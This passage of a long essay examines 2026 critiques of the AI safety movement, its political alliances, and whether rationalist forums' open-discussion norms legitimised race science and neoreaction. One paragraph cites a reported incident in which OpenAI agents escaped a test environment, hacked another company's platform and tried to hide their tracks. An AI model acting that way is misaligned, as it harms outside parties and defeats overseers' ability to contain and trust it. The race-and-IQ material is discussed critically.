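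segyges, the critic who analysed Alexander's 2014 email, chose sex. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, called everyone else in the field a smokescreen for Yudkowsky's circle. This would require evidence about thousands of people who have never lived in Berkeley. The article is more useful for a remark it reproduces by Roon, a senior OpenAI employee who posts under that name. Asked why people at AI companies rarely answered Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in public, Roon blamed "their sex cult and their high horse", among other things. Roon then called Yudkowsky one of the most powerful philosophers of the century and a good man. At least one insider thus found the community's reputation embarrassing and listened anyway.

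Williams (2026) objected to effective altruism over money, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Williams wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Unlike the other critics, Williams thought effective altruists opposed the industry too weakly.

The most common objection was that warnings of extinction are hype. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth enormous investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticised technology "prophets" who claim that only they can keep humanity safe. Branko Marcetic argued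 in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that exaggerating what AI can do encourages people to use it in war and medicine before it is ready. These arguments are about companies' motives and present harms, so they don't depend on LessWrong's discussions of race.

When Senator Bernie Sanders invited Chinese scientists to a discussion of AI's dangers in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen, both on the right, criticised him on patriotic grounds, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too.

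The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the forecasts themselves, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. He also cited a finding from IQ research, which Pinker had himself defended, that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Alexander argued that AI models follow the same pattern, since each generation has improved at translation, poetry and forecasting together. The forums' old interest in intelligence testing therefore still shapes the case for AI risk, but here it had nothing to do with race. Pinker (2026) began his answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by calling Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire", then disputed the doomsday scenario in *AI 2027*.

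Only Duncan and Maréchal made race science or neoreaction one of their main objections. These critics' articles are well known but not a representative sample. They suggest that the forum history was a secondary part of the case against AI safety in 2026.

### The alliances of 2026

Sanders, the best-known socialist in American politics, had more reason than most to avoid people with a reputation for tolerating the far right. Instead he moved steadily closer to them:

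- On 4 March 2026 he posted a video of AI experts he had met in Silicon Valley, including Yudkowsky. segyges wrote that Yudkowsky was advising him, but the video shows only that they talked.
- On 29 April he held the discussion with American and Chinese scientists. One of the participants was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.
- On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose this.
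- On 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
- For the following day he arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as the speakers.

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, organised the Assembly. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the planned speakers included Coxon, Steve Bannon, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Congressional Progressive Caucus chair Greg Casar and the president of a teachers' union. The Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and a leader of the National Association of Evangelicals were also due to speak, so Thiel's talk of the Antichrist had evidently not deterred every Christian leader.

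This coalition had begun to form in March, when the institute announced a statement of shared principles. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), presented the statement as the work of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI.

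The declaration calls for human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, and accountability for companies that cause harm. A group can support all of that without believing that AI will kill everyone. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, spoke at the Assembly. Critics of the pause letter had wanted attention to harms that were already happening, and the institute now included such harms in its own event.

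Some writers on the left also argued that AI poses a risk of extinction. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, defended Sanders against socialists who dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", or criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating its power. He cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, hacked another company's platform and tried to cover their tracks. Readers could find this concerning without trusting anyone from LessWrong. Jacobin, which first published the article, ran it with a caption calling for union power and state regulation to confront AI's dangers together, without "demonizing whistleblowers as tech bros".

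Nine days earlier, Garrison Lovely had also argued, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), that the risks were real and that reducing them would mean taking on the industry's power. With the articles by Seymour and Marcetic, the magazine published two pieces on each side in just over two weeks. All four writers focused on AI and the companies that build it, rather than on the politics of rationalist forums.

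### Who stayed away, and who came from the right

The closest thing to a refusal came from AI ethics researchers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to Sanders's April panel, with Maréchal as their guest. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) described the panel as the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism". They objected chiefly to the belief in extinction risk, and had never been part of Sanders's alliance with people who hold it.

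No signatory of the declaration or speaker at the Assembly seems to have withdrawn publicly because of the rationalists' history. Such withdrawals do happen, as in 2016, when five speakers and several sponsors pulled out of LambdaConf, a programming conference that had invited Yarvin to talk about his software. But Yarvin himself was speaking at LambdaConf, whereas the Assembly had no neoreactionary speaker. The history may also have kept some people out of the coalition without anyone knowing, because people who quietly decline an invitation leave no record.

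AI safety did have support on the right, but there is little sign that the forums produced it. Soares appeared on Tucker Carlson's show. A speaker at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of nationalists and traditionalists, discussed extinction risk and the AI race with China, then complained that LessWrong users had criticised the talk without reading or hearing it. That complaint is some evidence that the forums' tolerance had not won AI safety many conservative allies.

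Bannon was one of Yarvin's first readers near the White House, and in 2026 he shared a cause with Sanders and the Future of Life Institute. Thiel and Andreessen, who have also read Yarvin with interest, were among AI safety's fiercest opponents. An interest in Yarvin therefore predicts very little about a person's view of AI. Bannon told Axios that "oligarchs" had lied about the dangers of building AI without limits, a populist complaint that has no obvious connection to neoreaction.

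The clearest case of a right-wing patron helping the field is Thiel, who funded Yudkowsky's institute from 2005. LessWrong opened four years later, so the forum's tolerance for neoreaction cannot have attracted him.

AI safety groups have looked for messengers with no connection to the old disputes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where the groups coached people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips. The venue was popular with people worried about superintelligence and was probably Lighthaven.

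No pollster appears to have asked whether race science or neoreaction makes people trust warnings about AI less, or compared their effect with that of complaints about sex, money and hype. A general poll might not reveal much, because most voters have probably never heard of LessWrong. Curi's report lists voters' worries as jobs, the environment, the cost of living, mental health and children's safety. A survey of congressional staff and large donors would be more useful, since they are more likely to look into a movement's past before they work with it.

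## Do open-discussion norms license harmful ideas?

Duncan wrote in September 2026 that the rationalists had "incubated" race science and an affection for autocracy. Critics who say this kind of thing may be making any of four claims about a tolerant forum:

- Selection: it fills up with people who hold views that other forums ban.
- Persuasion: its readers come to accept those views.
- Respectability: outsiders conclude that the views deserve a hearing.
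- Unequal cost: the people under discussion bear most of the burden, and many of them leave.

Any one of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### Who joins a tolerant forum

Alexander gave the best-known account of selection in *Neutral vs. Conservative* (2017). He wrote that if someone founds a community where nobody will ever hunt witches, it will end up with "approximately three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches".

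His example was Voat, a Reddit copy that some users set up after Reddit banned various groups and restricted offensive topics. A few ordinary users moved there out of curiosity or principle, along with nearly everyone Reddit had wanted to get rid of. Voat was nothing like the old Reddit, even though its rules were much the same. A forum's character therefore depends on what other forums allow as well as on its own rules.

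An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Of 100,000 people, 1,000 hold a view that most forums ban. A new forum allows it, and 300 of those 1,000 join. If 0.5% of the other 99,000 also join, that adds 495 members, and people with the banned view make up 38% of the forum. In the table, only the share of the 99,000 who join changes.

| Share of other people who join | Other members | Members with the banned view | Their share of the forum |
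|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 300 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 495 | 300 | 38% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 300 | 13% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 300 | 6% |
| 30% | 29,700 | 300 | 1% |

The same 300 people with harmful views can be a large majority of one forum and barely noticeable in another. Their share depends on how much more likely they are to join than other people, so a forum can tolerate them without their becoming the majority if it gives others enough reasons to join.

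This fits the history fairly well. Most people came to LessWrong for reasoning and AI, and neoreactionaries never made up more than about 3% of those who chose a political label. The culture war thread offered little except political argument, and 7% of its participants called themselves alt-right. The Motte later stopped drawing members from the blog's other readers, and it probably moved further right. The thread also had a smaller share of Trump supporters than the country, perhaps because they had plenty of other places to talk.

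Alexander's remark about witches was mainly a criticism of exclusion, though critics often quote it as an argument against tolerance. He was writing about conservatives who had left universities and the mainstream press for outlets such as Fox News. As they departed, the institutions leaned further left, which drove out more of them. The new outlets were so bad that people in the old institutions felt their hostility had been justified. His explanation may be right, but someone who runs a small forum cannot change what Reddit or the universities do, and has to plan for the people who will turn up.

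In *Culture War Roundup for the week of October 27, 2025* (2025), a user of The Motte argued that Alexander had been too optimistic. The user said no principled libertarians would be left, because others would have shouted them down, driven them off or banned them. Someone replied that Alexander had been describing the refuges people flee to, not the places they flee from. The first user still had a point about refuges, because the invented case counts only the people who join. If 100 of the 495 ordinary members later leave in disgust, the share of members who hold the banned view rises from 38% to 43%.

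### Whether readers change their minds

Surveys show little sign that the forums moved their readers to the right. One LessWrong user compared several years of the site's surveys and found that the share of liberals had stayed about the same. In a 2024 reader survey cited in Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, about 35% of respondents were liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian, which leaves about 15% for all other labels.

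But a steady share can hide a lot of persuasion. Suppose 30 of a forum's 1,000 readers are neoreactionaries. Over four years, discussion there converts 20 more readers, while 20 of the neoreactionaries leave for sites of their own. If the forum has 1,000 readers at the end, the next survey will still show 3%. Political labels also miss smaller changes, such as a liberal who remains a liberal but now thinks hereditarians are probably half right.

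A community can move right without anyone changing their mind if the politics of its newcomers change. jenn proposed a theory of this kind in *jenn's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong. Around 2010 many newcomers came from atheist forums, and jenn thought they were unusually irritated when the dominant culture endorsed something obviously wrong, such as creationism. In jenn's view, the obviously wrong claims that people see online now tend to come from the social justice left, so the same temperament brings in people who are annoyed with the left.

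When others doubted that any shift had happened, jenn scaled the claim back to a small shift, citing more frequent links to Richard Hanania and Cremieux. Someone replied that LessWrong users had always discussed people like Yarvin. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a similar explanation for the change in tone at 4chan, an anonymous message board, saying that so many newcomers arrived during Trump's first campaign that they overwhelmed the old users instead of learning their habits.

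*Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) uses repeated surveys of the same people to study whether Twitter users changed their minds after Elon Musk bought the site in October 2022. The surveys covered more than 8,000 people and 145 questions. People who had used Twitter before the purchase became more conservative afterwards, especially on racial issues. They did not move right on climate, a subject on which Musk is less conservative.

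So a platform can change what its users think about race, but the study is a poor guide to how much this happened on the rationalist forums. Musk changed who ran Twitter, what it allowed and who felt welcome there, all within a short time. On LessWrong, by contrast, readers usually saw a neoreactionary's argument next to several replies, and the site's founder had rejected the movement.

Nobody seems to have done a similar study of those forums, although Alexander asked a suitable question in 2020. Readers rated their opinion of human biodiversity from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). He described it as the belief that races "differ genetically in socially relevant ways". The blog Measure is unceasing (2023) separated the answers of 993 effective altruists. Answers from one year can show how common an opinion is, but not where people got it. To learn that, Alexander would have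 had to ask the same readers again some years later, and ideally compare them with people who had stopped reading.

Without such a study, the only evidence of persuasion is individual stories. A few LessWrong users grew more sympathetic to undemocratic government after reading Yarvin, and others said that Alexander's two 2013 essays had put them off neoreaction. Mass conversion would probably have shown up in the surveys. A modest rise in the number of people who consider hereditarianism plausible seems quite likely, but the surveys would not have detected it.

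### How hosting makes an idea respectable

A forum can also help an idea without persuading any of its members. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex*, a blogger's compilation, accuses Alexander of aiding far-right ideas behind a style that implied intellectual seriousness. In this view, giving the ideas attention did harm, whatever Alexander concluded about them.

The philosopher Neil Levy argued in a 2019 paper on no-platforming that when a respected host invites someone to speak, the invitation gives the audience evidence beyond the speaker's arguments. It suggests that a competent person thought the speaker worth hearing. Levy calls this higher-order evidence, because it is evidence about how good the speaker's case is likely to be. Rebutting the speaker's arguments does not remove it. A debate with a famous opponent may even strengthen it, since famous people do not usually debate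 cranks.

The size of the effect depends on how selective the host is. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 5% chance of being credible, or odds of 1 to 19. If a blogger is four times as likely to write about a credible theory as about a worthless one, a post about the theory should raise the reader's odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the blogger publishes every theory submitted, the reader's estimate should stay at 5%.

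By this reasoning, an ordinary comment on LessWrong or The Motte adds little credibility to an idea, because almost anyone can post one. Alexander's long essay in favour of neoreaction probably added more, since readers knew he could have written about anything. The weekly list of "quality contributions" and the guest list at Manifest were also selective. A host can therefore more plausibly claim to be only allowing open discussion when defending comments than when defending the choice of guests.

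Rationalists can answer Levy that under their norms, people should judge the argument and ignore who is making it. A reader who managed this would ignore the invitation too. But few readers can check Richard Lynn's samples or a polygenic score, so they have to rely on somebody's judgment. In the replies to *RIP Culture War Thread*, the Slate Star Codex commenter Viliam observed that people considered worrying about superhuman AI silly when Yudkowsky did it and serious once Musk did. Another commenter, LadyJane, saw nothing wrong with that, because Musk had a record of success in technology and most people had never heard of Yudkowsky. Levy thinks reasonable people do judge claims this way. AI safety itself gained respectability from the people who endorsed it, so its supporters can hardly deny that this happens.

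Mary Kate McGowan, a philosopher of language, describes a different mechanism in her 2019 book *Just Words*. She builds on David Lewis's idea that a conversation has something like a game's score, which changes with each move. If someone says "my sister is coming" and nobody objects, everyone may then take for granted that the speaker has a sister. McGowan argues that any contribution to an activity with norms changes what people may properly do next, and that speakers can make such changes without having authority or intending to.

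On a forum, someone might ask how schools should respond to the genetic part of the racial gap in IQ. If nobody challenges the question, the next person can propose a policy, and anyone who then asks whether there is a genetic part seems to be changing the subject. Open-discussion norms offer some protection because they encourage people to object, but someone has to object each time a question like this comes up.

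The norms also rule out some objections. One former participant said the culture war thread forbade calling a polite advocate of an ethnostate a white nationalist. Such a rule keeps discussions calm, but it also lets a racist make his case while forbidding one of the natural replies, which is close to what critics mean by licensing.

McGowan's argument is more convincing about a single conversation than about a whole society. A regular at The Motte who gets used to debating ethnostates knows that people at work would react differently. Another commenter under Alexander's post suggested one way the effect could spread. In the commenter's example, people offended by gay pride parades began to ask why gay people couldn't just be gay quietly, and in doing so came to accept quiet gay people. In the same way, someone who argues with a white nationalist every week may come to see a mild hereditarian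 as moderate. This could happen without anyone becoming a white nationalist, but nobody has measured whether it happened on these forums.

### Who pays for the discussion

For most people on the forums, the race-and-IQ debate was a puzzle about statistics, but a Black reader had to watch strangers discuss whether people like them were born less intelligent. About 1% of respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey were Black (roughly six of 558), so not many people in any such discussion had much at stake.

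The low figure does not show that the debate drove Black readers away, because the forums drew heavily on programmers and science fiction fans and might have had few Black members anyway. But there is some direct testimony. For example, Habiba Banu said during the Bostrom controversy that she found these debates exceptionally hard. Former participants in the culture war thread also described liberals leaving because they were tired of answering the same claims.

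Open debate about race and IQ does harm even if hereditarians lose every argument. A comment raising the subject takes ten minutes to write, while a rebuttal may take an evening of reading the scientific literature. The people under discussion gain little from the rebuttal, since it only restores the position they had before.

In *RIP Culture War Thread*, Alexander described a trap for people who complain about threats to free speech. If they speak up, others reply that they evidently can speak, and if they are too frightened to speak, nobody hears about the problem. People whom the discussions drive away face the same trap. A Black user who stays and objects seems to be coping, and one who leaves quietly does not appear in the next survey.

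These discussions also harm hosts and readers. In the same post, Alexander apologised for what the dispute had done to his character. He wrote that he used to be willing to listen to anyone, but had become "afraid, bitter, paranoid" and quick to treat people who disagreed with him as enemies. He blamed the people who harassed him. Still, hosting the discussion had made him worse at open discussion. Asterisk also described social consequences for people who admit to reading rationalist blogs. However, a host chose to take that risk and a reader can stop reading, while the people whose ancestry is being discussed did not choose it.

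### The case for hearing bad arguments

In *RIP Culture War Thread*, Alexander sided with philosophers "from Voltaire to Mill to Popper" who would let everybody have their say. John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859), and it covers three situations:

1. The unpopular opinion may be true. People who silence it assume that they cannot be wrong.
2. It may be partly true. The accepted opinion is rarely the whole truth, and people find the missing part only by hearing the other side.
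3. It may be entirely false. People who never hear anyone dispute the truth hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

The race-and-IQ debate is a good test of the third situation. Someone who knows only that decent people reject hereditarianism cannot answer a hereditarian who points out that intelligence is heritable. The answer, which people learn by following the argument, is that heritability within two groups does not show what causes a gap between them. Mill also thought that people should hear a view from someone who believes it, which counts against relying on steelmanning, where people who reject a view make the best case for it.

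The benefit of discussion shrinks with repetition. A reader learns a lot from the first good exchange about heritability and almost nothing from the fiftieth, while the people under discussion are harmed each time. Mill was also mainly concerned with punishment by the state and the pressure of public opinion, and he did not say that every private club has to host every discussion. He thought circumstances mattered too: a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish a man for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

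Karl Popper offers even less reliable support for open-discussion norms. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he opposed suppressing intolerant philosophies as long as people could answer them with rational argument, but he claimed the right to suppress them if their followers refused to argue on those terms. The Holocaust denier on The Motte was polite, but comes close to Popper's exception because he or she ignored the answers and repeated the claims.

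Rebuttal is nevertheless useful. Most universities and newspapers ignored neoreaction in 2013, so anyone who searched for an answer to Yarvin's statistics was likely to find Alexander's. Public argument can also get people to commit to testable predictions. In 2018 Charles Murray predicted to Turkheimer that scientists would understand most of the genetics of IQ by 2025. He offered to fly at his own expense to the universities where his critics taught and sit through a lecture on who had been more right. Turkheimer (2026) recounted in *Charles Murray Replies About Our Bet* that he had claimed victory in *The Atlantic* in 2025, and that Murray had promised a reply in early 2026 but never wrote one. The bet was about intelligence in general and could not settle anything about race, but it showed how far a confident forecast had missed, which nobody would have learned if Turkheimer had refused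 to deal with Murray.

### What taboos do to trust

Defenders of open discussion also argue that a visible taboo makes experts harder to believe. If scientists would lose their jobs for supporting hereditarianism, the public cannot tell whether they reject it because of the evidence or out of fear. If every expert would deny it whatever the evidence, their denials give the public no information about whether it is true.

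According to Turkheimer, the geneticist David Reich accused hereditarians in 2018 of using academics' reluctance to discuss the subject as "rhetorical cover for hateful ideas". Reich's remedy was for scientists to discuss it more openly. Alexander's conduct gives the argument some support, since his 2014 email was much more sympathetic to hereditarianism than his 2021 public statement about Murray. Readers who know about the email have reason to wonder who else is withholding their views.

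In a survey of experts published in 1988, 45% of respondents said that the IQ gap between Black and white Americans was a product of both genes and environment, and 1% said it was entirely genetic. The rest chose environment alone, thought the evidence insufficient or declined to answer. Turkheimer considers the questionnaire flawed and the sample unrepresentative, and thinks scientists dislike saying that anything is 0% or 100%. An unrepresentative sample cannot settle what experts privately believe, but the defenders are right that the taboo makes it hard to get a better one.

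More openness might not restore trust, though. Hanania insisted that Reich secretly agreed with him even after Reich had published a long and frank account of his views. Letting scientists speak freely will not persuade someone who treats every denial as cowardice.

### Turkheimer and Cofnas on the cost of being wrong

Nathan Cofnas, a philosopher of biology, has made the most direct academic defence of inquiry into race and intelligence. In a 2020 article in *Philosophical Psychology*, he argued that scientists might soon find genetic causes for part of the gaps in intelligence between groups, and that avoiding the subject also does harm. If genes do contribute, he argued, policies and scholarship that assume a purely environmental cause will fail, and society will be morally unprepared for the discovery.

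In February 2024, Cofnas, then a research fellow at Cambridge, published a blog post called "A Guide for the Hereditarian Revolution", which caused an outcry. A commentary in The Japan Times (2024) noted that nobody at Cambridge seemed to have minded his post from the month before, which argued that people on the right are on average less intelligent than people on the left. The difference in reaction is less inconsistent than it looks, because people can change their politics but not their race, and no state has enslaved people for being conservative.

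In *The Cofnas Manifesto*, Turkheimer (2026) answered the guide with an argument he first made in 1990, that how sceptical a scientist should be depends partly on "the consequences of being wrong". He pointed out that around 1915 most experts on mental tests might have said that southern European immigrants were less intelligent than other Americans. Because wrongly declaring a race genetically inferior would do immense harm, he argued, scientists should withhold judgment on such a claim until they have very strong evidence for it.

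Philosophers call this an argument from inductive risk. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim does less expected harm than rejecting it only if

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly accepting the claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, any probability above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, the probability must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 99%.

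Under the formula, an idea's consequences affect how much evidence Turkheimer wants before he accepts it, but not its probability. Strong enough evidence would still oblige him to accept it. Hereditarians are therefore unfair when they accuse him, as they often do, of rejecting an idea because he dislikes its consequences.

Cofnas's 2020 article can be read as arguing that *R* is larger than people think. That is a sensible objection, but his own guide makes *A* look enormous. Turkheimer listed its proposals, with some help from the AI model Claude. In the society Cofnas describes, 0.7% of Harvard students would be Black, and Black Americans would disappear from nearly all high-profile positions outside sport and entertainment. Under its proposals, legislators should consider how policies affect the country's racial makeup, and "there must be some barriers set up between races". Cofnas also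 suggested guaranteeing major groups some leadership positions for a time, which softens the programme only a little. If people would act on hereditarianism in this way, accepting it by mistake would be catastrophic.

Turkheimer also complains that Cofnas gave no evidence. Without it, Cofnas cannot meet a 99% standard, however confident he is. He assumed that hereditarianism was true and that his opponents knew it, oddly including Murray, who has always expressed some uncertainty.

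The two men disagree more about what inquiry has found than about free inquiry itself. Turkheimer's rule restricts what people should conclude but does not forbid studying or discussing the question. On the forums, it would let a user ask what heritability means but would count against anyone who declared the matter settled. The Motte has a similar written rule that calls for more evidence for more inflammatory claims, but its moderators have usually enforced it as a demand for effort and politeness.

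A dispute in 2026 made Cofnas a cause on the American right. *Nathan Cofnas's "Hereditarian Revolution" Is a Dud* (Joseph, 2026) says he took a leading part, alongside the British press, in pressing Jason Arday, a Black sociology professor at Cambridge, to resign that August. Arday died by suicide nine days later. Cofnas's employer, Ghent University in Belgium, suspended him and then reinstated him under pressure from the Trump administration. *The IQ Hereditarian Ship Is Sinking* (Joseph, 2026) reports that Cofnas called himself a scapegoat in *The Wall Street Journal*. None of this affects whether his claims are true, and Turkheimer kept it out of his argument. But it shows that hereditarians can now have powerful protectors, so the picture of lone scholars facing a hostile establishment is out of date.

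### Where to draw a line

Anyone who wants to exclude some ideas has to say which ones. In *RIP Culture War Thread*, Alexander listed opinions that intelligent people defend politely, including the views that police officers are valid targets for violence, that Islam threatens the existence of the West and that *The Bell Curve* was right about everything. He wrote that each had at some time won over entire cultures, and that people who trusted the consensus would have been horribly wrong for most of history.

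He was right that consensus is a poor guide, but that doesn't mean a moderator can never be confident. People disagree about exactly when a man becomes bald, but they still agree about many cases. A forum could exclude Holocaust denial, because the evidence that the Holocaust happened is overwhelming, without ruling on harder cases.

Judging ideas by their quality is less reliable than it sounds. Beauchamp (2026) wrote in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* that he works hard to read opponents generously, partly because radical critics had helped him see the main weakness of modern liberalism. He still concluded that Yarvin has nothing of value to say. Alexander, who reads opponents with similar generosity, finds Yarvin's early posts interesting. If two careful readers can differ this much, a rule that admits only worthwhile thinkers will depend heavily on who applies it.

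Someone's influence, as well as the quality of their arguments, can be a reason to discuss them. Beauchamp thought Yarvin a fun curiosity 15 years ago, when Yarvin had few readers, but wrote against him at length once he had influenced powerful people. By then the public needed to know what Yarvin believed, however bad his arguments were, which is a good reason to analyse him but not to give him a platform.

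### Second thoughts

In 2025 Alexander wrote a subscriber-only dialogue called "Twilight of the Edgelords". He described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 377* as asking whether "heterodox centrists" should accept some of the blame for Trump. One speaker, Adraste, complains that all their good ideas have gone wrong. They taught people to doubt weak psychology studies and overconfident experts, then found an opponent of vaccines at the US health department. They also trusted clever technologists, who helped elect Trump. The other speaker, Beroe, replies that nobody can blame thinkers for what worse people do with their ideas.

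Alexander gave both speakers good lines, so the dialogue is not a confession. Adraste still believes that her ideas were true and is horrified by who picked them up, whereas critics of the forums say that they gave room to false ideas. But her complaint does conflict with the habit of judging a claim apart from its consequences, because she can no longer separate the two.

Some LessWrong users had similar doubts. In the discussion of jenn's theory, one pointed out that people on the site had worried a lot about cancellation by the left but had written no comparable posts about the Trump administration's treatment of its opponents. This user knew several rationalists who admired Hanania, voted for Trump and were surprised when he turned against free trade. Another user disagreed, saying most rationalists understood the right's anti-intellectualism well enough but ignored it because hardly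 any of them were tempted to join. A third recalled that about 60% of American rationalists were Democrats and less than 10% were Republicans.

The first user's explanation is plausible. People with left-wing colleagues notice left-wing mistakes, and they win approval for pointing these out on a forum whose users value unpopular opinions. Members could end up with excellent arguments against the left and only a vague understanding of other political groups, without changing how they vote.

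### Comparing the remedies

People who run forums have tried four main ways to deal with these problems.

| Remedy | Example | What it helps with | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the topic or its supporters | Reddit's bans | All four problems, on the site that bans | Concentrates the banned people elsewhere |
| Confine it to one place | The weekly culture war thread | Spares readers who don't want to see it | Attracts people who want little else, under the host's name |
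| Move it to a separate forum | The Motte | Gives the original host some distance | Removes the ordinary members who diluted it |
| Choose more carefully whom to honour | Guest lists, featured comments | Respectability | Does little about ordinary comments |

Bans work better than many rationalists assume, at least for the site that imposes them. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's closure of two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and one to racism. Many of the forums' users left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The other Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The study did not follow the people who left for sites such as Voat, so it cannot show whether hate speech fell overall.

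In 2014 Alexander expected young people to turn right. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought this had not happened, mainly because YouTube and Twitter removed the most extreme right-wing figures after 2016. Without them, the commenter argued, the movement lost its energy, and what remained could never be cool. The commenter admitted that the list of bans offered as evidence was not very scientific. The Twitter study is consistent with this argument, since users moved right after Musk reversed the site's policies, but he changed too much at once for anyone to attribute the shift to ban policy alone.

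A narrow ban does little harm to a small forum. Alexander banned the term "human biodiversity" in 2017, and his comment section survived. The danger is that bans on other sites send more people looking for another forum, and the last one that tolerates them gets nearly all of them. In the invented case above, that would raise the 30% figure.

Confining culture-war discussion to a dedicated thread kept politics from crowding out everything else on r/slatestarcodex, which was the problem the moderators had. It did nothing for the people under discussion, and it probably worsened the mix of participants by giving people who cared only about the culture war a reason to come.

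Separation best suits a libertarian temperament, since everyone can go where they like. Alexander had doubts about this remedy before the thread closed. In Slate Star Codex's *Freedom On The Centralized Web* (2015), he noted that many libertarians, like Yarvin, imagine small corporate states competing for residents. He thought the internet was about as close to that vision as anyone was likely to get, and he was "far from convinced". The example of Voat suggests that separation fails partly because the people with most cause to leave go first, and others don't want to join them.

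It also puts whoever takes over at risk. When the thread closed, Alexander advised anyone planning to host a broad political discussion to consider staying anonymous and to look for weak points such as advertisers and payment companies. The moderators of The Motte did much the same. Their forum survived, but separation left its users arguing about race and the Holocaust with fewer people who disagreed.

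Choosing guests more carefully restricts speech the least. If Levy is right, an invitation is a stronger endorsement than a tolerated comment, and declining to invite someone withholds that endorsement without silencing anyone. If Manifest had not invited Hanania, he would still have had his newsletter, and attendees could still have read and argued with it. The same applies to choosing which blogs to recommend and which comments to list as the best.

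A conference with 57 speakers cannot hear everyone, so its organisers have to judge people, though rationalists may object that they should judge arguments instead. Austin Chen already considered whether each guest was notable, interesting and likely to be good company. He could also have considered whether they had proposed sterilising people.
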